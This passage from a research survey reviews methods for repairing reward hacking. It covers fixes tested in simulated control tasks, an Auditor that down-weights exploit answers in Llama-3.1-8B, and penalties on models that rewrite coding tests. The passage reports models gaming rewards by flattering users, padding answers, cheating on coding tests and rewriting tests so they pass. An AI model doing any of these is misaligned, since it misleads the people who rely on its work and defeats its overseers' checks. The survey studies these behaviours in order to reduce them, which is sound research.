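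Researchers can study mild influence on people directly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were paid to assess short tasks, and a wrong verdict did them little harm. Participants in the persuasion experiments may have left with changed political opinions, which are harder to undo. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study advice about drugs or violence, partly because repeated trials on real people would have raised ethical problems. In one setting, they had to replace the simulator because its behaviour was not realistic enough. Research on more serious influence depends more on simulated users, which are also harder to check against real people.

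### Repairs and their measured effects

Several repairs from 2025 and 2026 correct the reward itself, whereas MONA and decoupled approval change what an agent learns to maximise or how it learns. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) first train an agent on a reward function written by a designer. An evaluator then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy, which need not be very good. A program uses the evaluator's preferences to learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high, and the cycle repeats.

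The researchers tested the method on four simulated control problems, not on language models. In one of them, an agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping onto a certain square makes all the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes. The agent first exploited the square, and the comparison then showed that this was worse than actually watering some of the tomatoes. Across the four problems, the method matched or beat every alternative, and its agents outperformed the reference policies. In the insulin-dosing problem, however, performance eventually declined when the researchers trained an agent on the repaired reward for much longer.

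The preferences came from a program that knew the true reward but made some random errors. The experiment shows that sound judgement can repair a bad reward function, but not what happens if the agent can mislead the judge. The method also learns from visits to the bad state, so it suits settings where those visits happen in simulation.

Beigi and colleagues' repair works on language models. They multiply each reward by the square or cube of the Auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine. Squaring lowers the reward for a typical exploit from 0.89 to about 0.04 (0.89 × 0.21²), but lowers the reward for a typical genuine answer only from 0.91 to 0.72. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

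| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After ordinary training | After training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The gains came with little loss of useful performance. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 after ordinary training, and the model solved slightly more coding problems. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits was less effective, leaving sycophancy at 43.1 percent and cheating at 32.3 percent. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was also fairly good at detecting long-windedness, and vice versa, but detection transferred poorly between either of these and cheating in code.

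Another repair uses the "shortcut" measure. *From Rebound to Remedy* reduced the reward for attempts that scored high on it, and test rewriting fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent in the larger model and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent in the smaller one. A simpler penalty, based on another language model's opinion of whether an attempt was cheating, lowered the rates to 31.6 and 23.6 percent, respectively. All four reduced rates are still many times higher than those of the models that had no access to the tests during training. The paper notes that restricting permissions is generally simpler than its repair.

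Such repairs are most needed where permissions can't help, as with a human rater, but they also work least well there. Beigi and colleagues say that their Auditor may miss failures that originate in the preference data itself. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where the preference data linked a bias to quality, two specialised reward models kept the keyword to at most 59 and 67 percent of answers. But the answers improved much less, beating the original model's in only 64 and 70 percent of comparisons. With a third reward model, the answers won more than 90 percent of comparisons, but nearly every answer contained the keyword.
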